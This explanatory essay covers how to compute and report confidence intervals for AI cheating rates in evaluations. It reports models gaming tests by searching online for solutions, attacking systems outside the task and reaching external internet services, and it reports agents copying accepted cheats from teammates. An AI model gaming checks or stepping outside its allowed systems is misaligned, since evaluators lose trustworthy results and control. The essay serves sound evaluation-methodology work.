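In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. All five models cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. Cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task.

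Intervals are necessary for ranking the models, though not for showing that every model cheated at least once. The counts alone are only enough to calculate a naive interval, which is 11.0% to 17.2% for GPT-5.4. A better interval also requires the number of tasks. For example, 475 runs could be 95 tasks with five attempts each or 19 tasks with 25 attempts each. With an ICC of 0.5, which is within the range measured for repeated attempts at GAIA questions, the half-width would be about 5.5 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second.

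The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is 3.1 naive standard errors. In an unpaired comparison with 95 tasks and the same ICC, it would be only 1.8 standard errors.

Strong correlation within tasks is plausible here. 茄子's report describes one case in which a configuration error made the task impossible to complete. The model kept looking for a solution and ran code to reach internet services outside AISI's systems. An error like this could trigger cheating in many attempts at the same task.

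### Agents that learn from one another

When agents share information, a large sample of them may contain few independent units. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could cheat to pass an automated check and could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated.

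Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An early cheat can therefore affect much of a network, so an interval for the overall cheating rate should treat each network as one cluster.

The influence persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. If half of all teams have seen such a cheat, and agents in the same team have nothing else in common, these rates imply an ICC of about 0.14 within teams, or a design effect of 3.7 for teams of 20. Earlier problems can therefore still affect results on the next one when an evaluator clears the shared record but keeps the agents' own memories.

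### What evaluation software calculates

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, runs its evaluations in Inspect, an open-source framework. Inspect's standard-error metric accounts for clusters if the evaluator specifies which field contains the cluster labels. Otherwise, it treats the samples as independent.

CAISI had too many transcripts to review by hand, so it also used Inspect to build a system in which language models search them for cheating. If one model scores every transcript, its systematic errors are a source of error shared by all the scores.

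The Python library *evalci* offers the cluster bootstrap, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for independent scores, and two kinds of ordinary bootstrap interval. It can read results from two widely used evaluation tools, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. It doesn't offer batch-means or self-normalised intervals, and its standard results table has no column for running order. The table can number repeated answers to the same question, but those numbers don't show what the agent did between answers. An evaluator who has kept the running order can calculate batch-means and self-normalised intervals with general statistical software.

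The library's own case study compares nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Results for individual questions weren't public, so the library's developer constructed independent scores that matched each model's published accuracy. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. The paper calls three an upper bound, because a paired comparison would have more power. But correlation between related questions could make the true number higher, and scores constructed from published averages can't reveal that correlation.

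### What a report needs to disclose

The most useful disclosure is a table with one row per trial. If that is impossible, the trial count and violation count for each cluster are enough to recalculate the clustered standard error of a pooled rate, or a t interval for the average cluster rate. For 25 environments, this takes 50 numbers per model.

| Information | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
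| Labels for the task, environment and any shared template | Choose the level of clustering |
| Trials and violations per cluster | Recalculate cluster intervals and see whether a few clusters dominate |
| Position or start time of each trial | Calculate batch means and self-normalised intervals |
| Time of each reset and what it cleared | Decide which trials could have influenced one another |
| Excluded trials and the reasons | Check how much the rate depends on the exclusions |
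| Versions of the agent software and the grader | Identify influences that every trial shared |

The report also has to specify which rate the interval is for, such as the rate on these 25 scenarios or on similar new ones. For parallel runs, it has to give both start and end times, because finishing order doesn't show which runs could have affected others.

Evaluators can disclose most of this without publishing the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but Faisal reports that it publishes results for each model and environment. Neutral labels such as "environment 7" would let readers recalculate intervals for the five areas of law that EU-Agent-Bench keeps private.

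*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) goes further and releases all the environments and agent traces from its benchmark of cheating on terminal and coding tasks. Each task contains planted, detectable opportunities to cheat, so a program can identify cheating without a model's judgement. Outsiders can use the traces to check individual scores as well as group them differently.

Evaluators need to describe precisely what they reset between trials. "Fresh environment for each trial" could mean that they restored the files but kept the agent's memory, or that they reset both but left a shared message board in place. Vaid's results suggest that either the memory or the messages could influence later trials.
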